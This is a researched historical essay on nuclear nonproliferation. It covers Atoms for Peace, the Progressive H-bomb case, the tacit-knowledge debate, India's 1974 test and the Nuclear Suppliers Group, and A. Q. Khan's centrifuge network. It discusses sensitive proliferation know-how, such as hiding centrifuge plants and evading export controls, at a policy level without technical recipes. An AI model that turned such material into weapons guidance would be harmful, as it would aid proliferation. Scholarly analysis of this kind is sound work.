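Reactor technology was still a US military secret at the end of 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share atomic energy for peaceful use, a programme that became known as Atoms for Peace. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* treats it largely as propaganda to improve the image of a country that was rapidly building up its nuclear arsenal. The United States also had commercial reasons to share, because firms could not export reactor technology while it was secret, and secrecy was protecting less and less as Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union had reactors at various stages.

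Congress relaxed the law in August 1954. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports. They made about a third public and opened another quarter to industry engineers who held a limited clearance.

The main release of nuclear information came at a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955. According to the IAEA, the UN's atomic agency, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and 1,428 participants attended. The American delegation gave full engineering details of nuclear plants running or under construction. A newspaper report of the time, *Industrial Use of Atom*, describes the delegation's chairman handing over eight volumes of blueprints and data. Visitors could operate a small working reactor, which the United States then sold to Switzerland for $180,000. The Soviet delegation released many measurements of its own.

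American and British officials had met before the Geneva conference to agree on what to hold back, but France was not party to their agreement. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986), the French nuclear chemist recalls that his country felt free to publish what it liked, and described at Geneva how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, which no one had published before. Ten years earlier, Groves had insisted on removing much of the plutonium chemistry from Smyth's book. Foreign availability limits secrecy just as it limits a ban on selling machine tools, except that one supplier of knowledge is enough and the supply never runs out.

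The United States did keep some control over materials. By 1961 it had signed 39 agreements to supply research reactors, along with uranium fuel that was not enriched enough for a bomb. Krige suggests that it may have favoured reactors that used enriched fuel because buyers would depend on American supplies and have to accept safeguards, whereas Britain, France and Canada were selling power reactors that ran on natural uranium. The United States also tried to restrict enrichment. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling gas centrifuges to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015).

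### The *Progressive* case, 1979

Governments had never published a description of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, explained it in an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials asked the magazine to cut the technical passages. When the editors refused, the government went to court.

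Morland said that everything in the article came from public sources. The government disputed this, and argued that even public facts can become dangerous when someone puts the right ones together. Judge Robert Warren agreed and barred publication on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably no "do-it yourself" guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large, sophisticated industry and inventive scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and finish sooner. He wrote that other countries might well get the bomb in the end, but that time itself can sometimes be very important, which is also the usual argument for export controls.

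The secret lasted about six months longer. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another paper then printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

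It is hard to find a country that gained from the *Progressive* article. Christianson notes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that none of the published articles contained the many intricate details needed for an actual design. The next country to claim a hydrogen bomb test was India, in 1998. That doesn't show the article was harmless, since a government could have used it quietly, but there is little visible evidence for Warren's fear that it would help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. The lawsuit drew far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have drawn alone.

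### The reply from tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so documents leave out much of what makes a bomb hard to build. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argue, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", because a later generation would have to repeat much of the original process even with the surviving textbooks.

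Part of the evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how badly the first designers underestimated the job. They recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the bomb tested in New Mexico in 1945, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

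Although Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Dennis describes these failures in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* and adds that the national laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 designers at that level.

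The Soviet comparison is weak evidence about bomb design. The first Soviet test came only 14 months after the production reactor started, and China's came nine months after its first weapons-grade uranium. Neither interval leaves much room for a long delay caused by unskilled designers, although both countries had received foreign help by then. Livermore's failures are better evidence, but its designers had chosen unfamiliar materials and techniques, which a country building its first bomb would have good reason to avoid. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

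Tacit knowledge probably matters more in the plants that make fissile material, as Soviet engineers found with their diffusion plant. Dennis's conclusion, which fits both kinds of work, is that a programme without the skills will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop.

The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute any of this, because its physicists never had to build anything. Frank, who declared it a success, also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The experiment does suggest that a few able newcomers could work out the ideas for a first bomb in a couple of years.

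### What a control can still reach

Governments can still control some weapons knowledge because it was never published. Weapons laboratories rely on large simulation programs that they have checked against real explosions. According to Dennis, between 10 and 30 per cent of US nuclear tests served to confirm such programs. Dobson and Selden could not see how to design a hydrogen bomb without testing, so secrecy about these programs and test results may still hinder a country that wants more than a simple bomb.

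Skilled people are harder to control. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their services. Dennis reports that one of them nevertheless seems to have trained Iranian engineers.

Equipment is easier to list and license, and over time it can replace skill. In Dennis's example from biology, copying DNA in a test tube once required a technician with "golden hands", but now any laboratory can buy a machine for it. When a machine does what used to take years of practice, selling or withholding it has a greater effect on what the buyer can do.

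The case for controlling fissile material and the plants that make it is stronger still, because the material takes longer to produce than the bomb takes to design. Dobson and his colleagues had a complete first design after about 20 months. Britain took five years from starting its plutonium works to its first test. Even if secrecy had doubled the design time to 40 months, a country that started both jobs at once and built at Britain's pace would have had its design ready well before its plutonium.

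## India's 1974 test and the agreement among nuclear suppliers

India shortened the slowest part of building a plutonium bomb by importing a reactor. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then agreed on common rules for nuclear sales. Over the following decades, the loss of imports held back India's nuclear power stations far more than its weapons. In the 1970s France did not complete plutonium plants it had sold to South Korea and Pakistan, more because of American pressure than because of the new rules.

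### How India made its plutonium

Canada supplied the reactor, called CIRUS, as aid, and it ran from 1960 to 2010. It used natural uranium, which India made into fuel itself, so India did not need to import enriched uranium. A natural-uranium reactor needs something to slow the neutrons without absorbing many of them. CIRUS used heavy water, a rare and expensive form of water, which the United States agreed to supply in 1956.

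Chemists extract plutonium from used reactor fuel by dissolving the fuel in acid and separating the elements, a process called reprocessing. India opened its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1964. An American company had designed it, and scientists had described the chemistry openly at the 1955 Geneva conference. The Indian disarmament coalition CNDP (2022) confirms that this plant processed the CIRUS fuel for the 1974 test. The device contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

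It is hard to show that India broke any rule. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) explains that the CIRUS reactor came without safeguards partly because Canada agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. India had merely promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana), and had made a similar promise about the heavy water. India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", an idea that was less strange then than it sounds now, since both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

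Both suppliers saw the problem coming. In 1970 the State Department told India that it would not accept a nuclear explosion for any purpose as a peaceful use of CIRUS plutonium. Indian officials replied that they had wide scope to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India after it stopped publishing figures on its plutonium production. In a cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, acknowledged that the two governments read the heavy-water agreement differently. He found "no dissimulation" in what India had said about its plans. (Raja Ramanna, who led the design work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.)

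By 1970 the suppliers could do little except object. India already had the reactor, the heavy water and the reprocessing plant, and in 1972 American intelligence thought India could produce a nuclear device within a year of deciding to. To prevent this, the suppliers would have had to refuse in the 1950s, when both were eager to share reactors.

### Rules for sellers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty already required its members to sell nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, along with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). But the treaty does not specify which equipment this covers. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen governments met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to work it out. This group, the Zangger Committee, produced a "trigger list",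 so called because the sale of anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

The list covered equipment but not technology, such as designs and operating know-how. It also did not bind France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty. American officials feared that other exporters would ignore the list if France undercut them.

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, decided in August 1974 to bring the main exporters together in secret. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the negotiations. The Soviet Union, Britain and Canada agreed to come. France hesitated because it did not want to join what poorer countries would see as a cartel, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. Kissinger assured the French that the group would decide by consensus,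 meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November.

Under these guidelines, a government that sells nuclear goods should:

- obtain a promise that the buyer will not use them for any nuclear explosion, which closed the loophole that India had used;
- sell items on the trigger list, which now included technology, only under IAEA safeguards and with physical protection;
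- insist that an imported enrichment plant stay at or below 20 per cent uranium-235 unless the seller agrees otherwise;
- show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants;
- control resale, including resale of items that the buyer derives from the imported plant.

The United States had wanted to require suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but the others would accept this only as a recommendation. A bigger argument was over full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and not just the imported ones. Canada pressed for them, but France refused because they would have imposed the treaty's obligations on countries that had not signed it. A buyer could therefore run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected plant of its own. George Vest, who led the American negotiators, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed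 many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. Stewart argues that it became a working body only in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and France's decision to join the treaty. In April 1992 the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to non-nuclear states, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. The treaty's members endorsed the same condition in 1995. The group also adopted a separate list of dual-use goods in 1992. Until 2011 it called only for restraint in enrichment and reprocessing exports. That year it added firm criteria, including that the buyer must belong to the treaty and comply with it.

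### What India lost

Canada froze its nuclear aid within days of the test. The United States reacted more mildly and sent a shipment of enriched uranium to the Tarapur power station in June 1974. But in 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, and India would not accept them. France took over the fuel supply for Tarapur, and China and Russia later did the same.

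The loss of heavy water hurt India more. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, India's own reactor designs all depended on it, and India also lost foreign help in building plants to make it. The two power reactors that Canada had been helping to build in Rajasthan give a rough idea of the delay. The first took about eight years from the start of construction to commercial operation, almost all of it before the test. The second, which Indian engineers had to finish without Canada, took thirteen. Some of the extra five years came from India's own troubles with its heavy-water plants, though foreign help might have prevented some of those troubles.

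Other suppliers partly made up for what India lost. When Canada stopped providing fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union supplied India instead, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The Soviet Union was a founding member of the suppliers' group, but the group's guidelines at the time required safeguards only on what it sold.

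India's nuclear power grew slowly. In the 1980s its planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts by 2000, but the country reached only about 2,700. The cut-off explains only part of this shortfall, since money was short and the atomic energy department had set unrealistic targets even before 1974. Meanwhile, India came to supply much of its own nuclear technology. Its engineers developed their own standard reactor from the Canadian design, and the country eventually made enough heavy water to export it.

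The weapons programme suffered much less. A few bombs need far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, and India could mine that much at home. No inspector had access to CIRUS, so it could go on making plutonium, and in 1985 India started a larger research reactor that it had built itself. In May 1998 it tested five more devices. India could have tested again much sooner if its leaders had chosen to, so the 24 years between the tests are not a measure of delay.

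The penalties may have helped deter Indian leaders from testing again, since after 1974 they knew what penalties another test might bring. The prospect of penalties can hardly have influenced the decision to hold the first test, if the Nuclear Weapon Archive is right that the foreign reaction surprised the government, which had not consulted its foreign policy experts. However, at least one of Indira Gandhi's advisers did warn her about sanctions, and American analysts had assumed in 1972 that India was fully aware of the risk.

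By 2008 India's mines could not supply enough uranium for even its small fleet of reactors, and many were running at about half capacity. The United States, which now wanted India as a partner, asked the suppliers' group to exempt India from full-scope safeguards. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had reservations, but the group agreed on 6 September 2008, after three days of intense American diplomacy. India promised not to pass on sensitive nuclear technology and to continue its voluntary halt in nuclear testing. It also put its civilian reactors under safeguards, but not its military ones.

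Imported uranium soon eased the fuel shortage. Critics of the exemption argued that it would also help the weapons programme, because India could now burn foreign uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that a lack of uranium had limited how many bombs India built. But by 2025 no American or French company had started building a reactor in India under the exemption, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers pay for accidents.

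### The French plants for South Korea and Pakistan

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. In April 1975 a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, signed a contract to build him a reprocessing plant. South Korean officials called it a training facility, but American officials replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*).

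The sale was within the rules. South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that April, and in September the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant. The United States opposed the sale anyway because it did not want a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. When a South Korean official offered to let American inspectors in, a State Department official answered that safeguards were not the issue.

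South Korea needed reactors and credit from the countries that objected to its reprocessing plant. A State Department memo in the National Security Archive proposed warning South Korea that if it went ahead with the plant, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a new power reactor. South Korea also accepted that it could not reprocess American-supplied fuel without American consent. *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (The Diplomat, 2023) reports that Canada made its own sale of a reactor to South Korea conditional on an assurance that the plant would not go ahead. South Korea cancelled the contract for the plant in January 1976.

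France did little to save the deal. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the chemist who had valued France's freedom to publish at Geneva, told the Americans that there was not much money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if the company recovered its costs. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) gives the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a larger part than most accounts do. Gaullists in his own government favoured nuclear exports and opposed him, so instead of cancelling the sale himself, he asked President Ford to get South Korea to withdraw and held up approval of the project in the meantime. France also wanted a powerful American computer and American help with its missiles at the time, which gave Giscard a good reason to oblige the United States.

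The suppliers' guidelines explain very little of this. They exempted existing contracts, called only for restraint, and were barely two months old when South Korea gave up. The talks that produced them were more useful. In November 1974, while discussing French participation, a French diplomat confirmed to the American embassy in Paris that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

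The pressure to cancel Pakistan's contract for a reprocessing plant swayed France, the seller, but not Pakistan. In December 1976 France announced that it would stop selling reprocessing plants, but Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976) reported that this would apparently not affect the contract with Pakistan. A month later, British officials noted that France had done all it could to show it was willing to cancel, while Pakistan would not concede before its elections. Stewart dates France's decision to notify Pakistan to March 1977. The two countries did not break publicly over the contract until 1978, by which time Pakistan was pursuing enrichment instead.

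American pressure sometimes failed with sellers too. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it refused to give up the contract. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews the American efforts in South Korea, Pakistan, Brazil and Iran, and concludes that optimism about such persuasion is misplaced. South Korea is the clearest success among the four, but it relied on the United States for troops, loans and reactor fuel, and few countries depend on it for all three.

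Even there, stopping the plant did not remove South Korea's basic incentives to build a bomb, as two of Kissinger's staff had warned. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a CIA history that dates the suspension of Park's wider programme to December 1976, eleven months after he gave up the French plant, and attributes it to "immense" American pressure.

### How much the agreement closes off

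The main argument for the suppliers' group is that both superpowers belonged to it. In most Cold War trade, a country that one superpower refused could turn to the other, but the group made that much harder for a country that wanted to buy a complete plant for making fissile material. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran later had to buy enrichment equipment largely in secret, which was slower and riskier than ordering a plant from France. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe has developed a general theory that nuclear weapons spread less when the great powers restrict the nuclear market together.

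The group deserves only part of the credit, however. Reprocessing proved a poor business, as Goldschmidt had said, so exporters had less to lose by giving up those sales. The United States also kept pressing individual governments, and it is hard to tell how many sales the guidelines would have prevented without that pressure.

Critics object that members bend or break the rules for customers they value. The guidelines are voluntary, and members face no penalty for ignoring them. In 1994, other members complained that Russia was supplying India with enriched uranium and a power station despite the new condition on safeguards. China joined in 2004 and went on to build more power reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them. The group later exempted India from the condition. All these sales involved power reactors and fuel, not enrichment or reprocessing plants, so they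 did not directly reopen the route that the French contracts had offered. But they weakened the bargain behind full-scope safeguards, because a country that had accepted inspections of all its nuclear facilities in order to buy reactors could see that India had got much the same access while keeping its bombs.

The group has 48 member governments and marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered for the group at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, reports that members agreed changes to the control lists after each of their last three annual meetings. In 2024 they finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided not to change their conditions for selling it. India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016, but neither has joined. China opposes admitting India while it remains outside the treaty, and several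 other members have their own doubts. The group decides by consensus, a rule Kissinger conceded to France in 1975, so one objection is enough to keep an applicant out.

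## Pakistan's centrifuges and the Khan network

By the time France backed out of the reprocessing plant it had sold to Pakistan, Pakistan was preparing to pursue a bomb another way, by enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken the designs from the Netherlands, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that nearly any state can now build simple centrifuges, whatever exporters do. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, thinks that Khan's help slowed his customers down and exposed them to intelligence services.

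### A plant that is easy to hide

The early enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous buildings and enough electricity for a city. A centrifuge plant needs far less of both. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that such a plant can look like any other factory, and that it gives off so little heat and gas that searchers must already know roughly where to look to find it. Its owner can also claim a civilian purpose, since centrifuges are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. The owner could then switch to making bomb material before other governments had time to react.

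American officials foresaw this. In a secret study of February 1960, Union Carbide, the company that managed the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few bombs. The study is included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

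The Soviet Union opened a centrifuge plant in 1957. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), the United States found out only when Russia disclosed it after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. China began centrifuge work in 1961, and American intelligence remained unsure about it for decades, even after an informant reported in the 1970s that China had made weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges.

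### A published design

Prisoners of war helped develop the Soviet centrifuge. In the summer of 1946 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, was in a Soviet detention camp when a German scientist took him to work at a research institute on the Black Sea, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. By 1953 he and his colleagues had helped perfect a simple, reliable machine, and they still remembered its principles when the Soviet Union sent them home in 1956. West Germany hired two of them. Dutch designers learned the basic ideas from another in a long talk at a conference. The US Atomic Energy Commission paid Zippe to repeat his work at the University of Virginia.

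The commission published Zippe's reports between 1958 and 1960. Its own rules called for secrecy, but officials doubted that the design had much potential and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. Between about 1960 and 1979, Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started centrifuge programmes, and Kemp found that almost all worked from the published reports.

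In 1960–61 the United States tried to make centrifuge research secret again, reaching an informal agreement with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify further work (Burr, 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the agreement would hold but thought it "worth trying". British experts warned that anyone could already use open sources to build a centrifuge that was inefficient but could still make bomb material. The talks leaked to the press, and the coverage made the centrifuge better known around the world.

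The American government, at least, kept the secret unusually well. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But secrecy could protect only the improvements that came after Zippe's reports.

### Khan's theft and Pakistan's purchases

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their improved centrifuges in a consortium called Urenco. Khan worked for one of its Dutch contractors. After India's 1974 nuclear test, he began copying blueprints for Pakistan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), his employer moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, as the Dutch authorities became more suspicious of him. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with the blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of parts and materials. In July 1976 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gave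 him his own laboratory.

The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints. Exporting countries' control lists described specialized enrichment equipment only in general terms, and much of what a centrifuge plant needs also has ordinary industrial uses. Pakistan could therefore buy many items that were not yet listed. It found sellers in several Western countries, and European and Canadian engineers helped it build a secret plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

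The suppliers tightened their lists slowly. The Zangger Committee did not specify which centrifuge parts its trigger list covered until 1984, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not have a dual-use list until 1992, when Pakistan already had its plant.

Listing the parts sooner would have helped only if governments had been willing to enforce the lists. The National Security Archive calls the American effort against Pakistan's programme "half-hearted", because Washington needed Pakistan for other purposes in the Cold War. Even so, Kemp thinks early detection allowed governments to obstruct Pakistan's purchases and delay the programme, though he doesn't say by how long. Perkovich, in *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them*, found no covert action or policy decision in the public record that would have made Pakistan give up altogether.

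Pakistan first tested a bomb on 28 May 1998, two weeks after India's second round of tests, but it could have built one much earlier, by most estimates in the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan's return. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush cut off most American aid because he could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb.

### Khan's customers

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987 from what investigators later identified as Khan's network. Iraq turned down a similar offer because it suspected a trap. Libya and North Korea also became customers.

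Libya got little for its money. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), reports that American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, but let the trade continue while they learned more about the network. They tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and had the ship diverted and searched in October 2003. In December Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. The seizure was probably not the only reason, since Libya also wanted relief from sanctions, and Montgomery suggests that it may have seen the programme partly as something to bargain with.

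Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Later that year the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and to make private trade of this kind a crime.

North Korea was a more capable customer. It chose a later Pakistani design than the one Iran and Libya had started with, and by about 2009 it was probably making the parts itself. Foreign governments had noticed its visits to Pakistan and some suspicious purchases, but couldn't tell how far it had got. In 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. In September 2009 North Korea announced that it was starting enrichment. Heinonen recounts in *Nuclear Proliferation Concerns* that fourteen months later it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant at Yongbyon, in a building that international inspectors had once monitored.

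North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make it happen sooner. But he did help North Korea acquire a second source of bomb material, and Montgomery accepts that this has probably enlarged the country's arsenal.

### Kemp's twenty programmes

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or imports that exporters can control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. MIT News' interview with him, *3 Questions*, gives the number of programmes as 21 and reports that his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

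Kemp found that 17 of the 20 countries started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover. Fourteen reached a machine good enough for weapons without foreign help. (Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number at 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.) The unaided programmes took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's eventual design took six years.

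Some centrifuge programmes had small teams. The American and British programmes of 1960 each had no more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. The staff knew almost nothing about centrifuges when they started. Australia's programme had between three and six people and took nearly six years, the longest of the unaided programmes. Kemp expects a country starting now to find the work easier because it would have better machine tools, desktop computers and far more published research.

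His sample may make acquiring centrifuges look easier than it is. All 20 countries in it succeeded, so countries that tried and failed do not lower the success rate or lengthen the average time. Many of the 20 were also rich industrial states, though India and Brazil were not.

"Without foreign help" also means only that these countries made their own centrifuges, not that they invented them. Almost all the programmes after 1960 worked from Zippe's reports, and by Kemp's own account the United States deliberately passed centrifuge technology to Britain in 1960, the year the quick British programme began. This help hardly weakens Kemp's case about the present, because the reports are still public. But it makes his two-year average a poor guide to how long the work would have taken if the Atomic Energy Commission had kept Zippe's reports secret.

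The comparison with Pakistan has a similar problem. Kemp blames Pakistan's slow progress on the stolen design, which was advanced, very hard to make and missing important details. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine but dropped it, and he thinks the country would probably have moved faster without the stolen design. But Pakistan in 1975 also had much less industry than Britain or the United States, and some of the extra four years must be due to that. Australia took about as long with a simple design and a tiny team.

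### Did Khan slow his customers down?

Khan's buyers did badly, even though Montgomery chose the network because it looks like the best possible case for the view that spreading technology spreads weapons. Khan offered designs, parts and a list of suppliers to governments that wanted them, but his plans were incomplete, many of the parts were used or broken, and his customers got none of the tacit knowledge of the people who had designed the machines. Khan himself said of Iran and Libya that they "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

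Khan's customers also became easier to catch because they needed the same parts. Once intelligence services knew what his centrifuge required, they could watch for those parts everywhere. Montgomery credits that knowledge with better export controls, the interception of the *BBC China* and the later sabotage of Iran's plant. He calls the overall result a success for non-proliferation.

Kemp, whose work Montgomery cites, agrees with much of this. In his chapter for Sokolski, he writes that Khan slowed his customers and, because he was being watched, also led to their discovery. The record of detection mostly supports them. Outsiders knew of Iran's programme within about six years, while the Soviet Union, which bought from nobody, hid its plants for 34 years. Libya is a partial exception, because it kept its programme hidden for about 16 years. Even then, American intelligence knew a lot about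 its purchases and very little about its work at home.

It is less clear that foreign help slows programmes in general. Experienced German engineers helped South Africa and Iraq, and Kemp thinks each country could have had a useful plant sooner as a result. Drawings and second-hand parts seem a poor substitute for people who have done the work before. But North Korea, which had the industry to copy what it bought, did well without such people, as far as anyone knows.

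Libya doesn't fit the argument well either. The claim that Khan slowed Libya down assumes that it would otherwise have built a simple centrifuge of its own. But Kemp names Libya as the clearest case of a state held back by its own institutions, so it might well have built nothing. Burr notes that experts dispute whether Khan's early sales gave Iran a useful head start. Pakistan, which still got the bomb, is the best example of a state that lost time to Khan's design.

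### From a machine to a plant

Kemp's two-year average covers only the time until a centrifuge is ready for mass production. A single centrifuge enriches a tiny amount of uranium, and only slightly. To make bomb material, a country must build a great many centrifuges, connect them and keep them running together. Union Carbide noted in 1960 that nobody was known to have run even two connected centrifuges successfully.

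The company estimated how long the whole job would take, up to the production of highly enriched uranium, and revised its figures in 1964.

| Type of country (examples from 1960) | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with some knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
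| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

These were forecasts, and the National Security Archive shows how much more pessimistic they became in four years, even though the company's own small team had meanwhile developed a working machine in 15 months. The 1964 figures also amount to an official guess that secrecy would delay an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by about two.

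Kemp accepts that building and running a plant takes more work than designing the centrifuge, but he thinks it is technically easier. Britain hired unskilled workers to assemble the centrifuges for its first pilot plant. The American team had a small group of connected machines running within 15 months, which shows that connecting them was possible.

The plants with available dates took longer than that suggests. The Soviet Union perfected its machine in 1953 and opened its first plant in 1957. Adding those four years to Kemp's two gives about six, close to Union Carbide's original estimates, although the Soviet plant was industrial and a country that wanted only a few bombs could build a smaller one. Pakistan took about ten years to get a weapon. Iran began testing its first complete set of connected machines in 2006, 19 years after its first purchase, though it worked in secret for most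 of that time and suspended work for part of it.

Most states may be able to build a simple centrifuge, as Kemp says, but producing the material for a bomb would still take several more years. His argument does not depend on speed, because a country can take six or ten years if nobody detects the programme.

### What controls can still do

Ordinary export lists do little against a state that builds a simple centrifuge for itself. Rules that require a licence for suspicious sales of unlisted goods could in principle cover the centrifuge's parts, but Kemp points out that they help only after somebody has discovered the programme and persuaded the other exporting countries that it is for weapons.

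This makes him doubtful about closing down black markets. Pakistan, Iran, Libya, Iraq and South Africa had all begun their own centrifuge work before they accepted outside help, and that help exposed several of them. He argues that if nobody is selling, the next country may persist with its own simple design and stay hidden.

One reply, suggested by Montgomery's account, is that the buyers went to Khan because they lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted a short cut, and that most future programmes will probably feel the same. All five countries turned to foreigners, which supports this view, at least as a prediction of what governments will try to do. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they found no seller. In either case, controls also help by giving warning, because a state that has to buy in secret can be watched. But to follow the Libyan purchases, American and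 British intelligence let Khan keep trading for at least three years after they learned of them.

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his view that they still restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and that in a few countries, such as Libya and Iraq, they make a badly run programme harder. Jenkins adds that a state forced to develop its own machines must spend time finding and fixing faults. A supporter of controls could accept all these claims about delay, but Kemp thinks governments rely too heavily on controls and should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

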